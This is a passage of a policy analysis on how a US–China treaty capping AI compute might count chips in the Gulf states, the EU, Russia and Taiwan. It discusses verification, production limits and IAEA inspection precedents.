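Investment has held up fairly well. The Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah (2026) reported in September that both countries were pressing ahead and that Humain hoped to raise an initial $2.5 billion from Saudi and foreign investors. In November a Saudi state fund agreed to lend Humain up to $667 million, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026). The loan shows that the Saudi government is still committed, but how much Humain raises from foreign investors will be a better measure of how risky outsiders think the region is.

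Under a cap on total compute, chips within range of Iranian missiles should count in full. They can train models as long as they are intact, and a discount would reward companies for building in dangerous places.

A discount makes more sense in an estimate of how much compute an ally could lend in a crisis. Suppose the UAE is 60% likely to side with Washington and would then lend half its compute, which gives it a weight of 0.3. If Iranian attacks would disable a third of that compute, the weight falls to 0.2. But a US–China crisis over Taiwan might not involve Iran, and then the weight should stay at 0.3.

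A treaty would also need a rule for destroyed chips. It could let the owner replace them outside the normal import quota after inspectors confirm the loss. Without that check, a company could report chips as destroyed and hide them.

The new building plans could make inspections harder. A dozen smaller sites, some inside mountains, would be safer from Iranian attack but much harder to count than one large campus, which is easy to watch from space.

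### What the Gulf states could bargain with

The Gulf states' most obvious asset is money. The Commerce Department puts the UAE's investment in the United States at more than $1 trillion, without separating pledges from money already spent. Gulf funds are also reportedly discussing a share in a $20–30 billion financing round (Lee 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*).

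The Gulf states can also offer land and power, which American companies find increasingly hard to get at home. AGSI's *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer* cites a Gallup poll in which 70% of Americans opposed AI data centres in their area. But the Gulf's offer has limits. At full capacity, the Abu Dhabi campus could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to Zanon's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026).

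China also gives the Gulf states some bargaining power, mainly through trade. It is one of their largest trading partners, and much of the money they have promised to invest in America comes from selling oil to China. As a supplier of chips, China gives them little bargaining power. The first planned deployment of Huawei's AI chips outside China, announced in Malaysia in 2025, involved only 3,000 chips. A Gulf government that broke with Washington could freeze payments or even seize the chips already in its territory, but it could not buy comparable replacements from China in large numbers.

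The UAE and Saudi Arabia both want to sell computing to foreigners. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, has presented AI services as a possible Emirati export (EconoTimes, *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*, 2026). DataVolt hopes to export compute from its Red Sea site (Martin, *Saudi Arabian data center firm races to export compute from NEOM*, 2026). With a ceiling on rentals by American and Chinese customers, both countries would lose many of their best customers.

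They would therefore probably ask for a lot in return for accepting a limit:

- **A generous starting number.** Humain's November loans include up to $373 million for grid connections that could serve 1 GW, but only enough chip funding for 25 MW. A ceiling based on installed chips would leave nearly all of that grid capacity idle. Both governments would want the treaty to count sites under construction.
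- **A guaranteed supply of chips.** They would want both powers to promise it, so that a new American administration could not simply withdraw it.
- **Permission to rent to both sides.** Washington would resist this, because it made the UAE cut its AI ties with China to get chips in the first place.
- **Help with air defence.** This would cost China nothing, but American forces would have to provide most of it.

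A ceiling of about 2 million H100-equivalents would let the UAE finish Stargate UAE if it gave up the other 4 GW. That may be a reasonable opening offer, since Stargate UAE has a customer and most of the other 4 GW exists only as plans.

### An extension of American capacity, or an independent pole?

Chinese negotiators could plausibly describe the Gulf sites as American data centres on foreign land. OpenAI uses Stargate UAE, and American companies are due to get most of the UAE's chips. According to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026), 50 MW of Humain's 84 MW expansion is for an unnamed American customer.

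American negotiators could reply that the UAE is becoming an AI power in its own right. Its national security adviser controls the company that probably owns Stargate UAE's chips, and its government can now import more chips without a licence. Emirati police or soldiers could take over the site within hours.

Control over access would be strong evidence of whether the site is Emirati or American. If G42 can give an Emirati ministry time on the cluster without asking OpenAI or Washington, the site is partly Emirati in practice, regardless of its label in the contracts. It is closer to an American site if OpenAI's staff approve every user.

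The ability to shut the site down is less informative, because both sides have it. The UAE can cut the electricity and OpenAI can withdraw its models, but neither ability would let the UAE run OpenAI's models itself. Inspectors should find out whether anyone in the United States can disable the chips remotely, since that would make seizing them much less useful.

It also matters how long the site could do useful work without American spare parts and software. A cluster that would fail within a month without them depends on the United States, but one with a large stock of spares, its own engineers and its own models could operate for years, until the chips wore out.

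For now, the evidence favours the first reading, because the main user is American and China cannot supply enough chips to replace Nvidia's. This could change if G42 and the Emirati government use their licence-free access to fill new buildings with chips for their own models and customers.

A treaty could allow for both possibilities by giving the UAE its own number in the annex and counting OpenAI's use against the ceiling on American rentals. It should then not also count the rented chips as allied compute, because that would count them against the United States twice.

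## The European Union and Russia: an ally seeking independence and a nuclear power with little compute

Most EU countries are American allies, but the EU is paying for data centres to reduce its dependence on American companies. Russia has very few AI chips but, like the United States, more than 5,000 nuclear warheads. Neither would rank high on a list of compute powers, and a treaty drafted from such a list would probably cause difficulties with both.

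### Europe's share, and who owns it

Recent estimates give the EU between 4% and 5% of the world's AI compute. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) lists about 500 large AI systems. The EU had 4.8% of their total compute in March 2025, according to *RAND Europe's response to the EU Cloud and AI Development Act* (Shamir and Negele, 2025). Later figures in the Federal Reserve's *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom* (2026) imply a share of 4.1% for July 2025. Both estimates use much the same data, which cover only 10–20% of world capacity, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is accurate. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future in AI, assumes about 5% today, but that figure includes Britain and Norway.

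Five percent of the 15 million H100-equivalents that existed in January 2026 is 750,000, or 5 of the running example's units.

It is harder to establish how many of those chips belong to American companies, because the usual figures measure cloud sales. American firms have 85% of the European cloud market, according to Synergy Research Group data in torre.news' *These four charts show how reliant Europe is on U.S. digital infrastructure* (2026). But the largest cloud companies own only a fraction of Europe's working data centres, according to Analysys Mason's *Hyperscalers are building and leasing high-power data centre campuses* (2026). They also lease space in other companies' buildings, and such tenants normally bring their own servers. SOMO's *EU’s data centre expansion will fast-track profits and power* describes the big American firms as the largest such tenants in the EU.

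Europeans own less than 1 of the 5 units if American companies own 85% of them, and 2 if the American share is 60%. The calculations below use 2, which may be too high. The attribution rule already puts the rest on the American list, so the argument over Europe's allegiance currently concerns very few chips.

### Seven gigafactories

In July 2026 the EU invited bids to build up to seven "AI gigafactories", large data centres for training and running advanced models. The plan would cost about €30 billion, of which the EU and its members would provide €10 billion and private investors the rest. Bidding closed on 12 November. The winners should be known in early 2027, and the gigafactories should start operating within 18 months, according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026).

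Most of the public money is still uncertain. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) reports that the EU has firmly committed only about €1 billion, which member states should match. The rest depends on a budget they have yet to agree on.

The tender asks for four sites with at least 75,000 advanced chips each and three with at least 100,000 each, for a total of at least 600,000. The Nvidia processors that Saudi Arabia's Humain is buying are each equivalent to about four H100s, so 600,000 of them would equal 2.4 million H100s, or 16 units. But if computing power cost as much as it did at the largest known AI data centre, the €30 billion budget would buy only about 4.5 units. Chips have been getting cheaper for the same performance, so 10 units is a reasonable middle estimate. Europeans would then own 12 units.

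The EU wants these gigafactories because its leaders fear that foreign suppliers could cut it off. A European Commission report listed the EU's five largest cloud providers, all of them American, and warned that dependence on such companies put continuity of service at risk (McNeil (2026), in *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories*). The fear has some basis, as Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* describes a backlash among middle powers after Anthropic abruptly suspended its Fable 5 model for all users because of an export-control order. But the gigafactories' chips will still come from America (Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*), so the EU would trade dependence on American cloud companies for dependence on American chip designers. That is some improvement, since a chip already in Finland keeps working if Washington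 blocks sales of new ones.

Without a treaty, Europe's share of world compute would end up roughly where it is now, even if its capacity grew fast. Europe 2031 projects that European capacity will rise from about 2 GW at the end of 2026 to almost 21 GW in 2031. Europe's share would reach 8% in 2028 and then fall back to just above 5%, because other regions would also be building quickly.

The same construction would matter far more under a cap. The world had about 30 GW of AI capacity when it had 15 million H100-equivalents, so at that efficiency 21 GW is 70 units, close to the American limit of 75 and almost three times China's limit of 25. American companies would own much of this capacity and would have to build less under a cap, and Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, points to shortages of land and grid connections. Even so, a Chinese negotiator who looked only at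 Europe's 5% share would badly underestimate how much compute it could have.

### Who could sign for Europe?

The EU negotiates trade agreements on behalf of its 27 members, which may not make their own. But under the EU's founding treaties, national security remains each member's sole responsibility, and four members (Austria, Cyprus, Ireland and Malta) are outside NATO.

A compute cap would involve both trade and security, because it would restrict chip purchases for security reasons and limit what armies and intelligence services could buy. The EU's law on gigafactories, the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026), avoids this overlap because it rests on the EU's powers over research. Those powers let the EU fund data centres but would hardly let it limit how many chips the French defence ministry owns.

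The EU and all its members would probably sign together, so every member would have to ratify, which can be slow. In 2016 the Belgian region of Wallonia held up the signing of a trade agreement with Canada, and the EU then applied most of it provisionally while national parliaments considered it. Nuclear inspections offer a more encouraging precedent. In 1973 Euratom, the European nuclear community, signed a joint agreement with seven member states and the International Atomic Energy Agency. France, which had nuclear weapons, made a separate agreement later. France might want separate treatment for its chips too, since Europe 2031 expects it to have 37% of European compute by 2031.

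Members also disagree about how much independence they want. Ireland is one of the 18 members that joined the gigafactory procurement, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission launches call for tenders to create several AI Gigafactories*. But in November, when the Commission received a plan for closing the AI gap, Ireland was defending American technology (NewsIreland.EU's *EU launches €500bn AI push as Dublin defends US tech* (2026)).

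### Three ways to treat the EU

Suppose the gigafactories are running and Europeans own 12 units. The treaty could count these units in an American bloc total, either through a shared quota or by pegging China's limit to a third of that total. It could make the EU a separate party with its own cap. Or it could leave the EU uncapped below a ceiling, here 8 units, and use an escalator clause to divide any excess 3:1 between the United States and China.

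| Treatment | US limit | China's limit | US and Europe compared with China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloc total, shared quota | 63 | 25 | 3.0 |
| Bloc total, pegged limit | 75 | 29 | 3.0 |
| Separate party, capped at 12 | 75 | 25 | 3.5 |
| Uncapped, with a ceiling of 8 | 78 | 26 | 3.5 |

China would like a bloc total best, because European growth could not worsen its position relative to the United States and Europe combined. Europeans would have good reason to refuse. Under a shared quota, each chip they bought to depend less on America would leave America one fewer, so Washington would want Europe to build fewer gigafactories. Under the peg, the 10 new units would raise China's limit by more than 3. Austria and Ireland would also be in an American bloc without belonging to its military alliance.

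If the EU joined as a separate party, Europeans would get a vote and a compute limit of their own, though they would have to agree on that limit among themselves. China would get a firm limit on the growth of European compute and a third party that might not always side with Washington. *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security* (Calcara, 2026) lists unpredictable American policy and European positions on China among the barriers to closer cooperation. But Beijing could see the arrangement as a second Western quota and ask for a slightly larger limit of its own in return.

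Leaving the European Union *uncapped below a ceiling* would be the quickest option to arrange, because it needs no European ratification. With a ceiling of 8 units, the gigafactories would trigger the escalator clause and give the United States 3 extra units for China's 1, which China would be foolish to accept. A ceiling of 12 would avoid the problem until Europeans built more.

A ceiling of about 12 units looks like the best start, if the EU publicly accepts it and takes part in reviews. Only 2 European units are at stake today, so delaying a treaty for 27 ratifications makes little sense. If the EU later wanted to build much more, it could negotiate a cap as a full party.

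The gigafactory law also provides a way to test whether the sites are independent. It requires the organisation that coordinates each site to be under European control, and it provides for agreements with foreign countries on whether companies controlled by those countries may join or use a gigafactory. If the EU signed such an agreement with the United States that reserved computing time for American companies, China could fairly ask that this time count against the ceiling on American rentals.

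### The machines that a compute count misses

The Netherlands can restrict the supply of advanced chips regardless of how many it owns. Lithography machines use light to print circuit patterns onto silicon wafers, one layer at a time. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of EUV machines. The Dutch government has kept these machines out of China since 2019.

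Europe 2031 considers EUV machines the main bottleneck in the growth of AI compute. It expects there to be about 700 of them by 2031. In theory, these could make enough chips between 2026 and 2031 for 780–870 GW of AI capacity, or more than 1 GW per machine. Two machines could therefore supply chips for as much capacity as all of Europe is expected to have at the end of 2026. In practice they would supply less, because factories also use the machines to make other kinds of chips.

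Measures of trade also don't account for whether a buyer could go elsewhere. The credit insurer Atradius, for example, ranks the Netherlands 11th in the world by the value of its exports of AI-related goods, according to Supply & Demand Chain Executive.

The Dutch government could not use this power freely. Machines already in factories would keep working, so a ban on new ones would mainly slow future growth. Withholding spare parts and service would have a faster effect. ASML's machines also contain American technology, which lets the US government claim authority over their export. Liu and Turobov (2026) caution in *AI supply chain country report* that neither a company's headquarters nor the location of its factories is enough to establish government control.

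Even so, China might want EUV machines more than a higher limit. A limit of 29 units instead of 25 would do little for a country that can't make good enough chips to reach it. The United States could drop its objection to sales, but its treaty with China could not promise the machines without Dutch consent, because EU law sets the export rules and the Dutch government grants the licences under them.

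If the parties agreed to limit world chip production, the machines would also help with verification, because inspectors could track 700 machines far more easily than tens of millions of chips. The treaty should therefore deal with lithography in a clause of its own and leave it out of Europe's chip number. The Netherlands would have a strong claim to a say in how that clause worked.

### How much compute does Russia have?

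Russia publishes no reliable total, but its spending gives a rough idea. Russian customers bought 62.7 billion roubles' worth (about $800 million) of AI accelerators in 2025, according to TAdviser figures cited in Tom's Hardware's *While the U.S. flip-flops on chip sanctions, China is building its own*. That would buy about 25,000 H100s at roughly $31,000 each. Three years of such spending would buy about 75,000, which is half a unit, or around 0.5% of the world's stock in January 2026.

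This estimate could be too high or too low. Russian buyers pay a premium for smuggled chips, so they get less compute for their money. But the most popular model was the RTX 4060, a cheap gaming card that offers a lot of peak speed for its price but is poorly suited to training large models. bne IntelliNews' *Russia is not even a contender in the global AI race* likewise found that Russian companies most often used Nvidia's A4000, a modest workstation card.

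Sanctions forbid the sale of advanced chips to Russia, but they still arrive through China, Turkey, the UAE and India. The Russian manufacturer Delta Computers advertises a server with up to 20 Nvidia H200s, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Kremlin Adapting Western Chips for Military AI*. Russia can't replace these chips with its own, because it only hopes to master 28-nanometre production, a technology from 2011, by 2030. An earlier plan, described in Tom's Hardware's *Russia Plans to Use Banned Nvidia H100 GPUs*, called for up to ten supercomputers with 10,000 to 15,000 H100s each. It would have given Russia no more than 1 unit.

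Estimates of how far Russia lags in AI differ widely. Industry leaders put the gap at about six months in 2025 (bne IntelliNews, *Russian AI accelerates but sanctions leave it trailing global leaders*, 2025), while the Jamestown Foundation puts it at three to five years. Chinese models may explain part of the difference. T-Bank, a large Russian bank, built its models on Alibaba's Qwen and says this saves up to 90% of the cost of training from scratch (The Russia Program, *Russia Is Drifting from U.S. to Chinese Technological Dependency*). A company that adapts a recent Chinese model can offer a fairly modern product even if it couldn't build the underlying model itself.

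### Could China put its compute there?

Russia's computing ties with China are mostly in software so far. Russian buyers can choose Chinese AI cards, but Nvidia still has about 84% of the market by volume. The Russia Program reports that when Moscow looked into having Chinese factories make its processors, they were unwilling because they feared American sanctions. China also has few chips to spare, since Huawei's output is still tiny compared with Nvidia's.

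A cap could change this by giving China a reason to use chips elsewhere once it reached its limit at home. Russia has plenty of energy and is unlikely to welcome American inspectors. The attribution rule would count Chinese-owned data centres in Siberia as China's, so China would need a Russian owner. Huawei could sell chips to a Russian state company, which would rent them to Chinese developers.

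Such a project would be hard to hide if it were large enough to matter. Europe 2031 puts China's share of world compute at about 5% in H100-equivalents but 11.5% in electrical power, so Chinese companies' chips need about 2.3 times as much power as the world average for the same work. On that basis, 5 units in Russia would draw about 3.5 GW, more than the grid capacity of all Russia's data centres in 2024, which was about 2.6 GW. Satellites could detect the construction but could not show who was renting the chips.

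The treaty should therefore assign Russia a low compute figure now and provide for monitoring any change. China could report every AI chip it sold to Russia and count any chips above an agreed level against its own limit until inspectors had confirmed who was using them. This would work even if Russia signed no agreement.

### What nuclear weapons add

Russia's nuclear arsenal protects it from the harshest ways of enforcing a treaty. Scher and colleagues' draft would let members attack a dangerous AI project in a country that had not joined, but no government would lightly bomb a data centre in a state with thousands of warheads. Threatening to cut off Russia's chip supply would have little effect because sanctions have already done so. Washington would have to offer something instead, such as lighter sanctions, which the war in Ukraine makes politically very difficult.

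Russia also has a reason to care about the terms, because better AI might help the United States find the submarines and mobile missiles that Russia relies on to survive a first strike. If Russian leaders thought a cap left the United States too far ahead, they could build more warheads or refuse nuclear talks until it accepted a lower limit. They already want British and French warheads counted in such talks, and could similarly demand that the cap count European chips. Russia could also veto UN Security Council sanctions against a country that broke the rules.

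Russia therefore has far more power to obstruct a compute cap than to improve one. A Russian promise to give up half a unit of compute is worth almost nothing to Washington or Beijing. Consulting Russia alongside nuclear talks would suit its position better than giving it an equal vote on compute limits.

A training threshold would make Russian consent much more valuable. Fifty of Delta's servers, fully equipped, would hold a thousand H200s, enough to complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP within weeks.

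### Is Russia to China what Europe is to the United States?

American negotiators could argue that if the treaty counts Europe with the United States, it should count Russia with China. Russian companies build on Chinese models and may come to rely on Chinese chips. In a US–China crisis, Russia would be much more likely to rent its data centres to China than to the United States. Formal alliance treaties would be a poor guide to which countries to count with China, since they would leave out Russia, a Chinese partner that is openly hostile to the United States.

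Chinese negotiators could reply that Europe's commitments to the United States are much stronger than those between China and Russia. Of the EU's 27 members, 23 belong to NATO, whose members promise to treat an attack on one as an attack on all. In their 2001 friendship treaty, China and Russia promised only to consult each other if either felt threatened. Chinese factories have also refused to make Russian processors, which suggests that Chinese companies value their access to American technology more than their ties with Russia. American analysts themselves treat Europe as part of a bloc. Rhodium Group puts every EU country in a "G7+" group with the United States, though it concedes that the members don't all take the same position on China.

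The Chinese argument is stronger on military commitments, but those are weak evidence about compute. European governments plan to spend billions to avoid relying on American data centres.

Counting both partners in full would look fair and barely change the ratio at first. Adding 2 European units and 0.5 Russian units would make it 77 to 25.5, or 3.02 instead of 3. Once the gigafactories added 10 units, it would rise to 3.4. China would therefore want any such rule to adjust its limit as Europe's compute grew, and the United States would want the same protection if Russia added Chinese chips.

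A simpler test would be whether the larger power can direct a partner's chips to its own use. At present, neither the 2 European-owned units nor Russia's half unit clearly passes, so both should have a weight of zero. If American companies reserved time in a European gigafactory, or Chinese companies rented a Russian data centre, that computing would count against the ceiling of the renter's country, regardless of what the two governments had promised to do for each other in a war.

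## Taiwan: how to treat the place where most advanced AI chips are made

Taiwan would be a minor entry in a count of installed AI chips. In the running example, its data centres probably hold only a small part of the 18 units outside the United States and China. But factories in Taiwan make most of the processors in other countries' data centres. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will produce 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026. Nearly all of those chips pass through one Taiwanese company. At 150,000 H100-equivalents to a unit, Nvidia's output would be about 153 units, more than the 100 that the example treaty allows the United States and China together.

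### From design to server

An AI chip goes through five main steps before anyone can use it:

1. **Design.** Nvidia, AMD, Google and other companies, mostly American, design the processors but do not make them.
2. **Logic wafers.** Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) prints the circuits onto silicon wafers and cuts them into logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating.
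3. **Memory.** SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States, make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory chips that supply the logic dies with data.
4. **Advanced packaging.** TSMC mounts the logic dies and the memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring. Ordinary packaging can't fit in enough connections.
5. **Servers.** Manufacturers, many of them Taiwanese, build the packaged chips into servers. Nvidia's newest system relies on 150 suppliers in Taiwan, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*.

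Estimates of Taiwan's share of the most advanced chips vary, probably because analysts define "advanced" differently. The Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, puts it above 90%, while Insurance Journal (2026) gives 62%. The higher figure is the better guide for AI chips. Scher and colleagues put TSMC's share of the market for logic chips used in AI at about 90%, and think only two or three plants may support the process used to make most of them.

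Production has begun to move to the United States, but slowly. In 2022 Taiwan had 92% of the world's capacity for the most complex logic chips and the United States had none, according to ITIF (2025). By early 2026 TSMC was running one of six planned plants in Arizona (Stimson Center's *All-In on AI*). Chips from that plant have still had to go to Taiwan for advanced packaging, TechSpot reported. President Trump expects the United States to have half of chip manufacturing by the end of his term, but the Council on Foreign Relations doubts the move will be fast enough to matter much for AI, partly because of labour and water shortages.

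### Three ways to count production

Suppose the world's chip plants can make 60 units a year, well under half of what Nvidia alone will produce in 2026. The United States is at its limit of 75 units and China is at its limit of 25. If chips last five years, the United States needs 15 new units a year to replace old ones and China needs 5. That leaves 40 units a year that only uncapped states may buy. Without anyone breaking the treaty, those states' total would rise from 18 units to 58 after one year and 98 after two, almost as many as the 100 held by the United States and China combined.

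| What the treaty limits | New chips allowed each year | Uncapped states after two years | World total after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed chips in the US and China | Replacements for the two powers, no limit for others | 98 | 198 |
| Output, assigned to the buyer's country | 15 for the US, 5 for China, no limit for others | 98 | 198 |
| Total output, as a shared resource | 26 for everyone | 30 | 130 |

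Counting only *installed chips* is simplest for inspectors, but it leaves the plants free to supply everyone else.

Assigning each year's *output to the buyer's country* would reveal the shift to uncapped states sooner, because chipmakers take orders long before the servers start running. It would not stop the shift unless those states had purchase quotas too. The count would also depend on knowing the real buyer. According to McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, TSMC illicitly made nearly 3 million logic dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024, which an inspector relying on TSMC's order books would have missed. Huawei's best chip of 2025 used two dies, so these were enough for about 1.5 million chips, as many as Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in all of 2026.

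Treating *production capacity as a shared resource* means limiting total output and then dividing it among buyers. In the example, the 26 units cover 20 replacements and 6 units of growth for everyone else.

American policy already treats capacity this way to some extent. The H200 rule described earlier protects American customers' share of manufacturing capacity as well as their orders (Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation*). CNAS (2026) argued in May that each chip sold to China is one fewer for American companies and allies. A treaty would apply the same reasoning to every buyer.

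A treaty could also count all the AI chips made in Taiwan toward Taiwan's total, which would give it the largest compute total in the world. But Taiwan sells most of these chips abroad and cannot make them without foreign designs and memory, so the total would be a poor measure of its ability to use AI.

### What inspectors should measure

A limit on production should be measured in H100-equivalents, because the same factory makes more computing power when it switches to a better chip. The Institute for Progress estimates that each H200 made for export displaces 1.7 times its own processing power in newer B200s. If a treaty limited factory inputs instead, a switch from H200s to B200s could raise the computing power produced by 70% without breaking the limit.

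Inspectors still have to choose where in the production chain to count. Counting wafers would mostly capture products other than AI chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) reports that the four leading American chip designers used only about 11% of the world's leading-edge wafers in 2024 and 2025, while most of the rest went into phones, PCs and other products. The same four companies took 80–85% of TSMC's main type of advanced packaging and, in late 2025, nearly all the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Limiting packaging and memory would therefore restrict AI chips while doing little harm to phone makers.

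Chip designers might respond by using other components. Epoch AI expects half of Huawei's 2026 chips to use a slower, more common kind of memory because high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is scarce. Inspectors would therefore also need to count finished chips, and use the packaging and memory records to check for chips missing from that count.

A memory limit would also make South Korea almost as important to the treaty as Taiwan. Memory made up about two thirds of the cost of AI chip components by the end of 2025, so Korean companies could lose at least as much revenue as TSMC. South Korea would have to consent too, although its status would be much easier to write into a treaty.

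The limit would also have to cover Chinese chip factories. Chinese regulators are considering a ban on local companies using foreign chipmakers such as TSMC, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. If they adopt it, a limit on Taiwanese output alone would restrict the United States and other buyers but not China.

If plants that can make 60 units a year make only 26, restarting the idle production lines would add 34 units a year, more than China's entire limit. Most of that output would probably go to American companies, so China could reasonably regard the idle lines as an American reserve. Scher and colleagues propose annual production limits partly to prevent this kind of build-up. A limit on output would require a limit on new factories, and perhaps an agreement to dismantle some packaging lines.

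TSMC's Arizona plants complicate any limit on factories. Liu and Turobov distinguish between what a country's companies supply, which would make the plants Taiwanese, and what factories on its territory produce, which would make them American. Location matters more for a production limit, because Washington could direct the plants' output in a crisis. But the plants should not count as a complete American supply while their chips still need packaging in Taiwan.

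### Writing a clause that both governments could sign

China claims Taiwan as part of its territory. The United States recognises the People's Republic as China's only legal government and does not recognise Taiwan as a state, but it sells Taiwan weapons and has unofficial relations with it. In May 2026 Chinese state media reported that Xi had warned Trump of conflict if the United States mishandled the issue.

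Even an ordinary counting rule could raise the question of Taiwan's status. The attribution rule proposed earlier assigns any chip "in China" to China. Under Beijing's definition of its territory, that includes every chip in Taiwan. Beijing would have to accept those chips on its own list or sign a definition of China that leaves Taiwan out. Washington would find it similarly hard to sign a document that put Taiwan's chips on China's list. Counting Taiwan as an American ally or making it a party to the agreement would imply a position that Beijing rejects.

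The safest wording would avoid defining either country's territory. An annex could list data centres and factories by address, assign each to a numbered group, and state that the groups have no bearing on sovereignty. Taiwan would have its own group. There is a precedent for a neutral label in the World Trade Organization, which Taiwan joined in 2002 as a "separate customs territory", a few weeks after China joined.

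American promises to Taiwan are another constraint. In the Six Assurances of 1982, which appear in the Congressional Research Service's *Taiwan*, Washington said it would not mediate between Taiwan and China or get involved in determining Taiwan's sovereignty. A US–China deal that set TSMC's output might not break these promises, but many people in Taiwan would think it came close. Taiwan should therefore negotiate its own commitment before the two powers sign anything that depends on it.

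Scher and colleagues acknowledge that Taiwan complicates their draft. They suggest Taiwan could adhere to the agreement without joining it, through a formal arrangement or a declaration that it considers itself bound by the agreement's principles. Taiwan would also accept routine and challenge inspections, the latter of which a party can request when it suspects a violation.

Other parts of the draft fit badly with this idea. Its limits on selling chipmaking equipment would make it hard for TSMC to buy new machines if Taiwan counted as an outsider, and would give China a veto over each purchase if Taiwan counted as a member. The draft also halts AI chip production at any plant that inspectors cannot monitor, so Beijing could create a legal case for shutting down most of the world's supply by blocking an inspection agreement for Taiwan. A separate arrangement for Taiwan would have to approve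 a set number of replacement machines in advance and keep production legal while the parties settled disputes about inspectors' access.

### Nuclear inspections without recognition

Scher and colleagues base their proposal on nuclear inspections in Taiwan. American officials carried out the first ones under a 1955 cooperation agreement, according to the *IAEA* page of Taiwan's Nuclear Safety Commission. In 1964 the United States and Taiwan signed an agreement that transferred the inspections to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The agency's board approved a new version in February 1971, eight months before the United Nations gave China's seat to Beijing. Taiwan left the IAEA that year, but the inspections continued.

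The IAEA's *The Text of a Safeguards Transfer Agreement Relating to a Bilateral Agreement* (1972) sets out a system based on lists:

- The American and Taiwanese governments jointly tell the agency when nuclear material or equipment moves from the United States to Taiwan, normally within two weeks of its arrival.
- The agency adds the item to a list for Taiwan and can inspect it. The list also covers any facility that contains listed equipment, and any plutonium or similar material that the facility produces.
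- While an item is on the list, the United States suspends its own right to inspect it. If the agency can no longer ensure that nobody is using the item for military purposes, it takes the item off the list and may give Washington what information it has. The American rights then apply again.
- Taiwan can send listed items to another country only if suitable inspections will cover them there.

This system would suit chip factories fairly well, and nobody would have to state whether Taiwan is a country. American machines at a TSMC plant would go on the list, then the plant itself and the AI chips it made. TSMC could export the chips only to places that accepted inspectors. If the inspection agency lost access, the United States could step in under its own agreement with Taiwan.

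Later changes also avoided the question of recognition. In 1998 Taiwan accepted the IAEA's stricter inspection measures through an exchange of letters between its regulator and the agency. A 2025 IAEA safeguards report mentions "Taiwan, China" in a footnote, beside a disclaimer that its choice of names expresses no opinion. China has belonged to the IAEA since 1984 and has tolerated the inspections, which is the best evidence that it might tolerate similar inspections for chips.

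But the nuclear agreement was already in place when Taiwan lost its seat in the United Nations. The government in Taipei signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968 and ratified it in 1970, when Washington still recognised it as the government of China. Beijing later declared those acts void. Scher and colleagues simplify this history when they describe Taiwan as following the treaty without having signed it. After 1971 the IAEA and the United States only had to keep existing arrangements going, whereas a chip agreement would be new, and Beijing would have a say from the start.

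The nuclear inspections also did not limit how much electricity Taiwan could generate, whereas a limit on chip production would shrink its most important industry. Many Taiwanese also believe that the world's need for their chips helps to protect them from attack. Taiwan would want something substantial in return, such as guaranteed orders or stronger American security commitments, though Beijing would strongly oppose those commitments. TSMC would also worry about trade secrets, so it would probably insist on inspection by a neutral agency and the right to reject individual inspectors.

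Ending Taiwan's work on nuclear weapons took American pressure and intelligence as well as inspections. Taiwan's research reactor had been under safeguards since October 1969 (IAEA, *The Text of a Safeguards Agreement*, 1969). In 1988 Washington made Taiwan shut it down after a senior nuclear scientist, who was a CIA informant, fled to the United States with evidence of a weapons programme. The United States has similar influence over TSMC through the company's machines and customers, but Chinese officials might not trust Washington to use it against a company that mainly supplies Americans.

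### If Taiwan's output stopped

A blockade of Taiwan would leave installed chips where they are but cut off new ones. RAND's *Supply Chain Interdependence and Geopolitical Vulnerability* describes an exercise in which American officials and industry representatives considered the loss of Taiwan's chips and generally found no good short-term options. RAND concludes that the countries best able to withstand the loss would have the advantage.

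The US economy as a whole is probably less exposed than China's to a loss of chip supply. Epoch AI traced chips through input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others, and estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to semiconductor supply shocks. Insurance Journal's estimates for the first year of a war over Taiwan also show larger losses for China, at 11% of GDP compared with 6.6% for the United States. Those figures include the other costs of a war, so they only loosely support Epoch AI's result.

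AI compute could be an exception, because China has a domestic supplier. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's output in 2026 will be under 4% of Nvidia's, which comes to 880,000 H100-equivalents, or about 5.9 units. The share is at most 6% even at the extremes of its estimates. In December 2025, McGuire projected that Huawei's share would be about 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027, even on very generous assumptions about its production. Both studies rely on the two companies' published plans, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be.

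Huawei's output could also fall. Its best chip of 2025 contained TSMC logic dies and Korean memory, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its stock of foreign parts in 2026. If Huawei then had only Chinese HBM and its output fell to around 1% of Nvidia's, it would make about 1.5 units a year, based on Nvidia's present output. Even if it smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as China made in 2028, it would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output.

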